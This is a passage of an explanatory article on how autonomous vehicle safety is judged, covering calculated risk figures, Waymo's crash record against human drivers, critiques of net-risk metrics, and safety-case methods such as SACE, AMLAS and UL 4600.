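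The final check is whether the machine behaves on the road as predicted. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's system is operating within the expected norms, but they publish no figures, and Werling works for BMW. The most important prediction, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, would take a long time to confirm because it means one severe injury in almost seven million hours of automated driving.

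### Is a rough number better than none?

Calculated risks tend to look more exact than they are. BMW's example gives the risk from the blocked lane with a margin of error of about 20% in either direction. That margin covers only the sampling error from 100,000 simulated cases, and it would shrink if more cases were run. It does not include uncertainty about the inputs. A sensor that missed nobody in 1,000 trials could still have a miss rate of 0.3%, three times the value used in the calculation. Input errors also multiply when several parts have to fail together. In one passage, Werling and colleagues print the three sensors' miss rates ten times too low, and a team that used those values would underestimate the probability of a double miss by a factor of 100.

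Some scores only resemble probabilities. Taken literally, the ship planner's limit of 0.15 would allow a route with a 15% chance of a catastrophe at a single point, which Gezer and colleagues did not intend. Experts set the strength of each influence in the network, and nobody has calibrated these strengths against accident records, so the scores can be used to rank channels by danger but not to measure how dangerous each one is. A harbour authority that saw only the final score could easily misunderstand it.

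Defenders of calculation reply that people have to make these decisions anyway, and that a stated number can at least be challenged. Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate figures often lead to more consistent decisions than words alone. They also point out that the ASIL tables in ISO 26262 already imply a limit on risk, which is the same for every hazard regardless of how many there are.

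A comparison can also be correct when the totals are wrong. If every frequency in the shuttle's table is double its true value, the true total is 0.45 rather than 0.90, but the more sensitive brakes still rank worse. The figures are therefore much better evidence for choosing between two designs, or for deciding what to test next, than for claiming that a machine is safer than a human driver. That claim needs support from crash records after release.

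The most serious danger is that a company will stop searching for hazards once its total is below the limit. With a limit of 1.0 and a result of 0.90, it has little reason to continue, even though the total includes only the scenarios that somebody listed. Adding a separate row for unseen scenarios could reduce this danger. In the shuttle's table, that row would range from 0.04 to 4.

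## Is a good crash record enough to show that a system is safe?

Unlike a calculated risk, a crash record also covers scenarios that nobody thought of, provided the vehicles have met them. Many people therefore consider a fleet safe enough if it has driven far enough and hurt fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance, whatever its hazard analysis shows. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an organisation of US state safety offices, comes close to this view. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

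In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers, a test of net risk called positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that a vehicle should pass this test but argue that passing is not enough.

### How many miles does it take?

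When the commission reported, nobody had driven far enough to apply the test to deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, had worked out the distance. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far that a vehicle with rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

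e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Showing that a self-driving system's death rate is below a given limit would take about 275 million miles, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the injury rate is below a limit would take only about 4 million miles.

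Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before launch. That is still true for a new company, but some companies launched anyway and accumulated miles by carrying paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and was adding more than 4 million a week.

The 275-million-mile requirement applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The benchmark is a national average that includes motorways and motorcycles, so it is a poor match for a taxi in San Francisco.

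### What Waymo's fleet has recorded

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage on a public data hub, which covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that American operators must file with NHTSA under a federal order. For each type of crash, the hub gives the percentage reduction against human drivers and the number of crashes avoided. From these we can work out how many crashes Waymo had and how many would be expected of human drivers over the same distance.

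| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the last column allow for chance in Waymo's own count. If serious crashes happen independently, a fleet that records three could have a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Dividing by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 58, but that number would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the difference.

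The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report. Waymo's (2026) figures for the end of March imply three serious crashes where 50 were expected. The fleet therefore had no confirmed serious crash in the following three months, when human drivers would have had about eight. This is a very good result, but the newest crashes are also the most likely to be missing a police report. If three unresolved cases turned out to be serious, the overall reduction would fall to 90%.

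The improvement varies with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, which is almost half of all its injury crashes.

### Where the human figure comes from

The expected crash numbers matter as much as Waymo's own and are harder to establish. To estimate them, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic mileage for the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. It then makes three adjustments or choices that can change the result considerably.

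One adjustment to crash rates accounts for where the cars drive. If a city's human drivers have eight crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is 3.5. A robotaxi company that does three quarters of its driving in the centre and has four crashes per million miles looks worse than that average. But human drivers with the same mix of streets would have 6.5, so the robotaxis are considerably better. Waymo weights its benchmark this way, area by area.

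Waymo also corrects for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,020 to about 700, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

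Crash rates for humans and robotaxis must also be measured in the same unit. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human benchmark should count crashed vehicles too. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so an analyst who counted crashes instead would set the benchmark at just over half its correct value.

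Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so its record is no guide to winter driving in Chicago.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that this study also found the largest reduction at intersections. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles had found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the result has barely changed as the mileage has grown.

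### Do outsiders get the same answer?

The most thorough independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. To compare robotaxis with human drivers fairly, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi data instead of adding unreported crashes to the human data. They read the description of every crash reported from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that test.

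Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, although this figure is based on only two crashes.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, so the researchers checked their choices against mentions of the police in the federal data. By their percentages, the police were involved in about 90 of the crashes they had excluded, and there was no sign of police involvement in about 70 of those they had counted, so the errors roughly cancel.

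The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes there and 76% fewer injury crashes, while the hub reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how often human drivers crash. IIHS estimates that they are in 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to location, since IIHS used the average for the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy streets where its cars work. The weighting is right in principle, but it makes much of the San Francisco result depend on a model of where crashes happen. A cautious reader could take 76% as the lower estimate and still conclude that the cars injure far fewer people.

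The IIHS data also indicate how close the record is to showing whether Waymo's vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. On ordinary streets in Waymo's first four cities, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, or about six in 271 million. Over that distance, a fleet could have no more than one fatal crash for its rate to be statistically significantly lower. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024, but only about one would have been expected by then at the human rate. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

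Empty cars make the injury figures look better than the driving alone would. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody on board. Jang compared crashes above a severity threshold and found that 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, against 28% of those with driverless cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injuries, which is good evidence of how well the cars drive.

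A crash rate per mile does not account for the extra traffic that robotaxis create. If half of the fleet's miles are driven without passengers, it has 1.34 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, compared with 0.67 for every million miles overall. That is still 64% below the human benchmark. Waymo says that robotaxis would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% before they caused a net increase in crashes. This understates the case, because at 18% of the human crash rate, robotaxis could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced without increasing crashes. The result is different for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, because their trips don't replace human driving.

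### Companies that publish no mileage

Almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American operators must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for all the others, but could not say whether any of these numbers was high.

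Where mileage data were available to outsiders, crash rates differed between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California's records to compare robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, and found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. One company's record is therefore weak evidence about another's cars, even in the same city.

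Jang included every operator by comparing the types of crash they have, which requires no mileage data. A language model sorted the companies' written crash descriptions into the categories that federal statisticians use for human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of automated-vehicle crashes as of human crashes. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes on most measures. The automated vehicle ran into the other vehicle in about one in nine of the more severe rear-end collisions. The pattern was similar when Waymo was excluded, but so few crashes remained that the estimate is very uncertain.

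This method can show how a company's vehicles crash, but not whether they crash often. Its results also depend heavily on who writes the crash description. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the language model classified only seven of them that way based on the company's account.

The newest fleets have driven too little for their crash records to show that they are safe. Tesla's fleet had covered about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. At the human rate that IIHS measured, a fleet would have one or two police-reportable crashes over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would be weak evidence of safety.

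### The case against relying on net risk

Koopman and Widen first criticize the baseline. A new car with automatic emergency braking should crash less often than the average car, which is older and may not have it, even if the driving software contributes nothing. Suppose that over the same distance, average cars have 100 crashes, new cars with human drivers have 70, and the same new cars have 85 when the software drives. The company can truthfully report 15% fewer crashes than average, although the software made its cars more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver-supervised feature that found 11% more crashes with the automation on than off.

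Judging by insurance claims, newer cars explain little of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in the newest generation of cars. Compared with all human drivers, the reductions were 88% and 92%. Tesla's supervised system has no such comparison. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) suggests that a fairer baseline would be Teslas that people drive themselves with the safety features on.

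Koopman and Widen also object to totals that hide harm shifted onto vulnerable people. Waymo's record offers some reassurance here too. The hub shows 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. But it doesn't list children, road workers, wheelchair users or firefighters separately, so readers can't tell from it whether the risk to any of these groups has risen.

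Koopman and Widen point out that courts do not weigh a driver's good record against a particular act of negligence. Someone who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian is guilty even after 40 years without an accident, and Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same standard. They would also count every crash, including those that are legally someone else's fault, because a fleet that brakes for no visible reason could be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without ever being legally at fault. Waymo does count crashes regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into human-driven ones, though the uncertainty range just extends to no difference.

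Software changes are a harder problem. A long series of software versions drove the 271 million miles, and some of them are no longer in use. Waymo replies that researchers have always pooled different versions of safety technology, and that most of its miles are recent. Both points are fair, but they concern the average of past versions, and a new release could be worse. Suppose that a new release stays in service for six weeks, or 24 million miles, and doubles the rate of every kind of crash. The company would record about 32 injury crashes instead of 16 and would probably notice, but only after people had been hurt. It would expect 0.5 serious-injury crashes instead of 0.3, so it would most likely see none in either case.

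The possibility of a rare disaster is the strongest of these objections. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, while every car in a fleet can receive the same faulty update on the same night. Waymo has avoided about 55 serious-injury crashes, and a single update that caused 55 would cancel that benefit. Its total of three such crashes shows that no such disaster has happened since it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. But by the same formula as for deaths, six years without a disaster rule out only disasters that happen more than once every two years on average. The interval of 85% to 99% does not account for this risk, because it assumes that crashes are independent.

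### What does waiting cost?

People die on the road while developers and regulators look for better evidence. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how such a delay affects road deaths. In one scenario, American consumers can buy autonomous cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver, and the cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, early introduction has saved 1.1 million lives in the model, compared with 580,000 for the later one. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined.

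The model assumes that early cars will improve because their software learns from the miles it drives, and much of the result depends on that assumption. It also compares extremes, since few critics are asking for a delay of 20 years. Kalra thought the right time to introduce the cars was when they were somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect, because public anger over one crash could stop the industry. Uber and Cruise each eventually closed their programmes after a single notorious crash. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a company that develops autonomous vehicles and says that he had no influence on the work.

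Waymo's record now allows a more modest version of the calculation. The company estimates that its fleet prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days. Taking every car off the road for a month to repair a fault would then result in nearly four crashes that the fleet would have prevented. The estimate assumes that human drivers would have covered all the same miles, including those Waymo's cars drove without passengers, so the true number may be about half that. Even so, a regulator who orders a pause should expect the fault to be at least as dangerous as the pause. Restricting the cars only on one type of road or at one time of day would give up much less of the safety benefit.

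Defenders of the technology also object to the double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the human record. People do not have to drive 275 million miles before they get a licence. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told Congress that the state licenses them on the basis of a driving test, even though the test does not prove that they will drive safely.

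The comparison with human drivers is less favourable to the machines than it looks. A regulator who approves bad software may put thousands of bad drivers on the road, whereas an examiner who passes a bad driver adds only one. The examiner can also assume that ordinary life has taught the driver things the test does not cover, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. And the state judges licensed drivers by individual acts rather than by their average, fining them for passing a stopped school bus however few crashes they have had.

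How much safer autonomous vehicles should be than human drivers is partly a question of values. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which people would tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at a hundred times. Measured by serious injuries, Waymo is about 19 times as safe, with an interval from roughly 7 to 94. That passes the lower standard, and the top of the interval is close to the higher one.

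### One dangerous habit in a good average

Even a perfectly measured average crash rate gives almost no information about a particular behaviour. A fleet that drove 200 million miles a year with Waymo's present injury rate would have 134 injury crashes, 82.2% fewer than the 754 that human drivers would have. If the fleet met 200,000 stopped school buses a year and drove past 1% of them, and a child was stepping out during one in every 2,000 of those passes, it would hit one child a year. That would raise its total to 135 and lower its reduction to 82.1%, a change too small to detect among normal year-to-year variation.

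Driving past stopped school buses should still be corrected, because the child's death or injury is avoidable and a human driver who did the same would lose their licence. An engineer can find the problem by counting the buses that the cars pass, 2,000 a year in this example, without waiting for the one collision. This is how Waymo can have had recalls as well as a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

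Waymo's crash comparison leaves out some harm. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police databases do not list untouched vehicles either. If a cyclist swerves around a robotaxi that has stopped abruptly and falls under a van, the comparison does not count the crash. It also does not count the harm done when a robotaxi delays an ambulance. The comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways for a separate result.

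Koopman and Widen wrote when robotaxi companies had a few million miles each, and they doubted that anyone could measure net risk for years. That doubt is now out of date for one company's injury risk on city streets. Their other objections do not depend on the number of miles, and Waymo partly accepts that a good crash record is not enough. It says the hub is not meant to establish what a reasonable level of safety is, and it does not approve new software on the crash record alone. For that it relies on tests and acceptance criteria, which it sets out in a safety case.

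## Can a safety case hold the whole assessment together?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers find hazards and measure risks by other methods, and use the safety case to explain why their hazard analyses, calculations, tests and crash records together justify putting the machine into service. Safety cases are well established outside road transport. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit them, and international standards recommend them for railway electronics and radioactive waste.

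### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the shuttle stops before it reaches a person in its path". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim, and why several smaller claims together establish the main one.

Most safety standards list the documents they require but leave out the argument for why those documents show that the machine is safe. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document without learning that argument. The standard's writers had fairly simple safety functions in mind, and their reasoning may not hold for a machine that adapts its behaviour to a complex situation. In a safety case, the developer has to write the reasoning down, so a reviewer can challenge it.

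Suppose a company runs ten of the imaginary shuttles and makes this main claim: "On the route between the station and the hospital, stopping is an acceptably safe response to a fault or an uncertain classification." It might support the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops before it reaches a person in its path | It detects people far enough away for the brakes to work | Track tests with dummies; fault tree for sensors and brakes |
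| Vehicles behind it can stop too | It slows down near parked cars, so it rarely has to brake hard | Stopping trials with a van behind |
| It moves off only when nobody is in danger | Cameras cover every side, and the operator's permission expires after two seconds | Trials with dummies in the blind spots |
| Stopped shuttles block no more than one ambulance a month | Shuttles rarely need to stop | Records of stops during test drives |

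The main claim follows only if these are the only ways stopping can hurt someone. The company needs evidence for that too, such as an STPA table that two teams completed separately.

A reviewer then challenges the row about ambulances, using the earlier calculation that ten shuttles would block about one ambulance a day. Safety engineers call such a counter-argument a defeater. This one succeeds because blockages described as happening "rarely" would still happen too often.

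The company responds with a rule that a shuttle on a narrow stretch must drive on to the next passing place before it waits. To cut blocked ambulances from one a day to one a month, the company needs the rule to fail in at most about 3% of cases. If it stages 100 stops and the shuttle reaches a passing place every time, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The staged stops must have the same mix of causes as stops in real service, because a shuttle with a dead motor can't reach a passing place.

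The new rule also weakens the claim about people in the shuttle's path. A shuttle that keeps driving when it cannot classify an object might hit that object, so the company has to limit the rule to objects outside the path and repeat some of the dummy tests. Two teams working from separate hazard files could easily have missed this conflict.

Suppliers can write parts of the case. Adler and Klaes describe a component that detects factory workers with an infrared camera. Its maker can claim that it detects people reliably, provided their body heat shows through their clothes. The robot's manufacturer builds its own case on that claim and passes the condition on to the factory, which may have to restrict what its workers wear.

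### York's method, stage by stage

The University of York publishes SACE, a free method for building safety cases. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages, which developers repeat as the design changes. At the end of each stage, they put their results into a ready-made pattern of claims and evidence.

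Hawkins and colleagues begin with the **operating context**, which covers what the machine does by itself, in what conditions, and in which scenarios. Too little detail can hide a danger. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area, they recommend listing children and adults separately instead of as "people". For an office robot, "wall" is too coarse because lidar may not detect a translucent one. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

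Next, the developers identify **hazardous scenarios** by examining each point at which the machine has to make a decision. They compare what is really there with what the machine's world model contains, and work out what would happen under each option. Hawkins and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that meets an object and a car that meets a cyclist. For the shuttle, part of the table might look like this:

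| Person in the path? | Person in the world model? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Drive on | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Slow down | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Steer around | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Drive on | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible collision from behind |

Hawkins and colleagues mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction even when the machine is right to stop, so a team using this method may well think of the ambulance. They also mark steering around the object as safe, which is too lenient for a street, where a cyclist may be alongside. The table also grows quickly as objects are added. With a person ahead, a cyclist alongside and a van behind, each present or absent both in reality and in the world model, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 situations. With four possible decisions in each,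 the table has 256 rows.

The developers then write a **safe operating concept**, which specifies how the whole machine must behave to keep these scenarios safe. It can include a reduced operating domain for use after a failure. In one of the guidance's examples, a hypothetical passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed to a safe place using its short-range ones, which would often be better than stopping on the spot.

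In the **safety requirements** stage, engineers translate the concept into requirements for individual parts. At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 5.6 metres in half a second and then needs about 21 metres to stop with moderate braking. The perception software might therefore have half a second to detect any person in the lane within 27 metres. Engineers must check that each requirement preserves the intent of the concept. This one doesn't, because it leaves out a child on the kerb who is about to run into the lane.

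The **design** stage covers how the machine copes with faults and surprises. Hawkins and colleagues recommend redundancy but warn that identical components share the same weaknesses. Where the requirements call for it, developers add an independent monitor that checks the machine's behaviour against fixed limits during operation. A reviewer who did not work on the design assesses it, and for a high-risk machine the reviewer may have to come from another organisation.

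The team uses FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP to look for hazardous failures that the design itself could introduce. Hawkins and colleagues suggest extra guide words for autonomous machines, such as "erroneous but credible". In one of their examples, a shuttle's cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so it may drive too close to the footpath.

A separate stage covers **operation outside the intended context**. The machine must detect the boundary of its operating domain, often from an indirect measurement. A car might treat the rainfall that triggers its fast wiper setting as its limit, provided it can handle heavier rain than that. The developers also examine every transition across the boundary. A machine that is outside its domain and under human control, for example, should never switch back to driving itself. If a person is supposed to take over, the safety case must show that they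 have enough time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering. At 40 km/h, the shuttle would travel 390 metres in that time, almost a tenth of its route.

The last stage is **verification**, by testing, simulation or formal proof. In a formal proof, engineers show mathematically that a model of the machine always has some property, such as never moving while a door is open. The proof covers every case in the model, but the model may leave out something important, such as a door sensor that sticks. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise using proofs together with tests.

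SACE covers a single machine up to its release. It does not cover safety management in service or the combined effects of several machines working together. The shuttle company would have to add both, because ten shuttles block far more ambulances than one.

### Learned software

York has a companion method, AMLAS, for components that use machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) turns a requirement for the whole vehicle into one that engineers can test on the learned component. In its example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The network draws a rectangle around each person it detects, so the requirement becomes that no rectangle may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole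 person.

The developers then argue that their training data suit the task. For the shuttle, this would mean having enough images of people on wet roads in low sun. They show that the trained network meets its requirements, test it on data they did not use in development, and check that it still performs well on the vehicle's computer.

AMLAS takes for granted that the vehicle's requirements are correct. A network could draw every rectangle perfectly and still give the vehicle no information about which way a person is walking. McDermid and colleagues therefore add two analyses that connect AMLAS to SACE:

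- **Understanding (SAUS).** Analysts use a modified HAZOP to look for errors in the world model that could lead to a dangerous decision. The woman's lost positions in the Tempe crash are an example.
- **Decision-making (SADA).** Analysts look for decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect. Uber's one-second delay before hard braking is an example.

The distinction helps a team choose a remedy. Better cameras would not have removed Uber's delay.

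McDermid and colleagues also describe SOCA, a social acceptability process in which developers argue that the machine's benefits and harms are fairly distributed, that it respects people's autonomy, and that its workings are open enough to scrutiny. The results help define "sufficiently safe" in the safety case. The shuttle company would have to explain why patients in ambulances should accept any extra delay for the sake of passengers travelling from the station. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance* now includes PRAISE, an ethics framework for such arguments, and the BIG Argument, a framework that joins York's methods into one overall case.

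### Keeping the case true after release

UL 4600 gives developers more freedom to choose their method than SACE, which prescribes a sequence of activities. UL 4600 instead supplies long lists of prompts, which are topics that developers have to consider. Koopman and Widen say that these encourage developers to think about unusual features of the operating domain. A list that draws on other companies' experience can help a team find a hazard that its own analysis missed, such as a vehicle rolling away while a technician is charging it. The standard also recommends adding up the individual risks, which makes it harder to hide a large total behind many small entries.

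UL 4600 goes further than SACE after release by requiring developers to keep testing the safety case with safety performance indicators. For the shuttle, a useful indicator would be the number of times it stops to wait before reaching a passing place.

The fleet makes two stops an hour, a quarter of them on narrow stretches, so the rule applies 12 times a day, or 84 times a week. At the permitted failure rate of 3%, the company should expect two or three failures a week, and would see seven or more in only about one week in 70. Seven failures in the first week would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is false. At that rate, a shuttle would block an ambulance about once in 12 days, so the company could well discover the problem before any patient was delayed. The problem would never appear in crash records, because these failures don't cause crashes.

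The indicator works only if the company has decided in advance how many failures will make it act. Otherwise the company will be tempted to explain away the first week with too many failures.

### Waymo's approach

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The main claim is that the whole ride-hailing service, including remote staff and roadside help, poses no unreasonable risk. The paper divides hazards into three groups: those built into the vehicle, such as a sensor's blind spot; those that come from how it drives; and those that come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into a car.

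For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which are targets that the evidence has to meet. Favarò and colleagues use five dimensions to check whether the criteria for driving behaviour leave gaps:

| Dimension | What the criteria should cover |
|---|---|
| Severity | From minor harm to deaths |
| Role in the conflict | The car causes the problem, or responds to someone else's mistake |
| Type of ability | Obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts, avoiding collisions |
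| Condition of the system | Working normally, or with something degraded |
| Level of detail | Single events, and overall rates |

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, for example, cover a normally working car that has to respond to another road user's mistake. The table shows that the company needs other evidence for conflicts its own car causes and for a car with a failed sensor. The last dimension also addresses part of the criticism of net risk. Favarò and colleagues accept that overall rates alone may hide poor performance in a particular scenario, so they also want criteria for single events.

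Waymo decides whether a release is ready by using expert judgement and comparing test, simulation and road results with its targets. Favarò and colleagues treat this decision as a prediction, which the company then checks against the cars' performance in service. They distinguish lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, which measure risky behaviour before anyone is hurt. In their approach, reviewers work down from the main claim to check that the criteria are reasonable and together sufficient, and up from the evidence to check that each method was rigorous and covered enough situations.

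Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it does not contain the safety case. Stopped school buses clearly belong in the framework, under traffic law and single events, yet Waymo's cars drove past them. Without the safety case, readers cannot tell whether the company's target was too lenient, its tests were too few, or the decision-makers accepted a known weakness.

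### What have audits and trials shown?

Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, an independent testing company, audited how Waymo manages its safety case, reviewing policies and interviewing staff over several months. The auditors concluded that the safety case programme followed the guidance of AVSC, an industry consortium, and met the international standard for assurance cases. They also approved the remote assistance programme after a site visit of several days. A year earlier, according to Waymo (2024), TÜV SÜD had reviewed the company's work with emergency services.

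The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, although the public account of it comes from Waymo itself. The auditors assessed how Waymo creates, checks and manages its claims, so the audit does not show that the main claim is true. Waymo announced the result in November 2025 and filed its recall over school buses the following month.

York's methods have had less public scrutiny on vehicles in service. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy says companies, regulators and government bodies are using both SACE and AMLAS. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was wider experience with AMLAS, including in healthcare decision aids and a satellite system that detects wildfires. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is the most informative example because it comes from researchers who had no part in developing AMLAS. It uses AMLAS to build a safety case for the learned part of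 an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, a process that requires 34 separate items of evidence.

Other engineers have applied the approach in new settings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for trains that are still at the concept stage, so developers can judge whether a design is feasible before they spend heavily on it. *ACCESS* (2024) builds a safety case for an underwater vehicle and supports it with a formal proof about the vehicle's safety controller. These projects show that engineers can complete a safety case for an autonomous machine. Showing that safety cases make machines safer would require comparing these projects with similar ones that didn't use a safety case.

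### How can a safety case mislead?

The people who write a safety case usually want the machine approved, so confirmation bias may lead them to look for evidence that supports the main claim and stop when they have enough. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Nancy Leveson, and hope to reduce it by publishing their method. Publication makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the results, but it does not help outsiders find evidence that the company left out. A better protection is to assign someone to try to disprove the case. In the shuttle example, a reviewer looking for problems overturned the claim about ambulances with a short calculation.

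SACE leaves in place the weakness that Koopman and Widen found in UL 4600, where developers can largely decide what "safe" means. It assumes that someone else has already supplied an acceptable definition, but agreement on one is hard to reach. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation in which none of the three standards offered for automated cars won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver.

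Official rules only partly define acceptable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* finds that the EU and UN regulations both use human driving as the baseline but leave unclear how a developer should deal with anything beyond overall accident statistics. Hawkins and colleagues add that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. A safety case doesn't solve this problem, but it states the definition on the first page, so a fire service or a cyclists' group can object to it if the company publishes the case.

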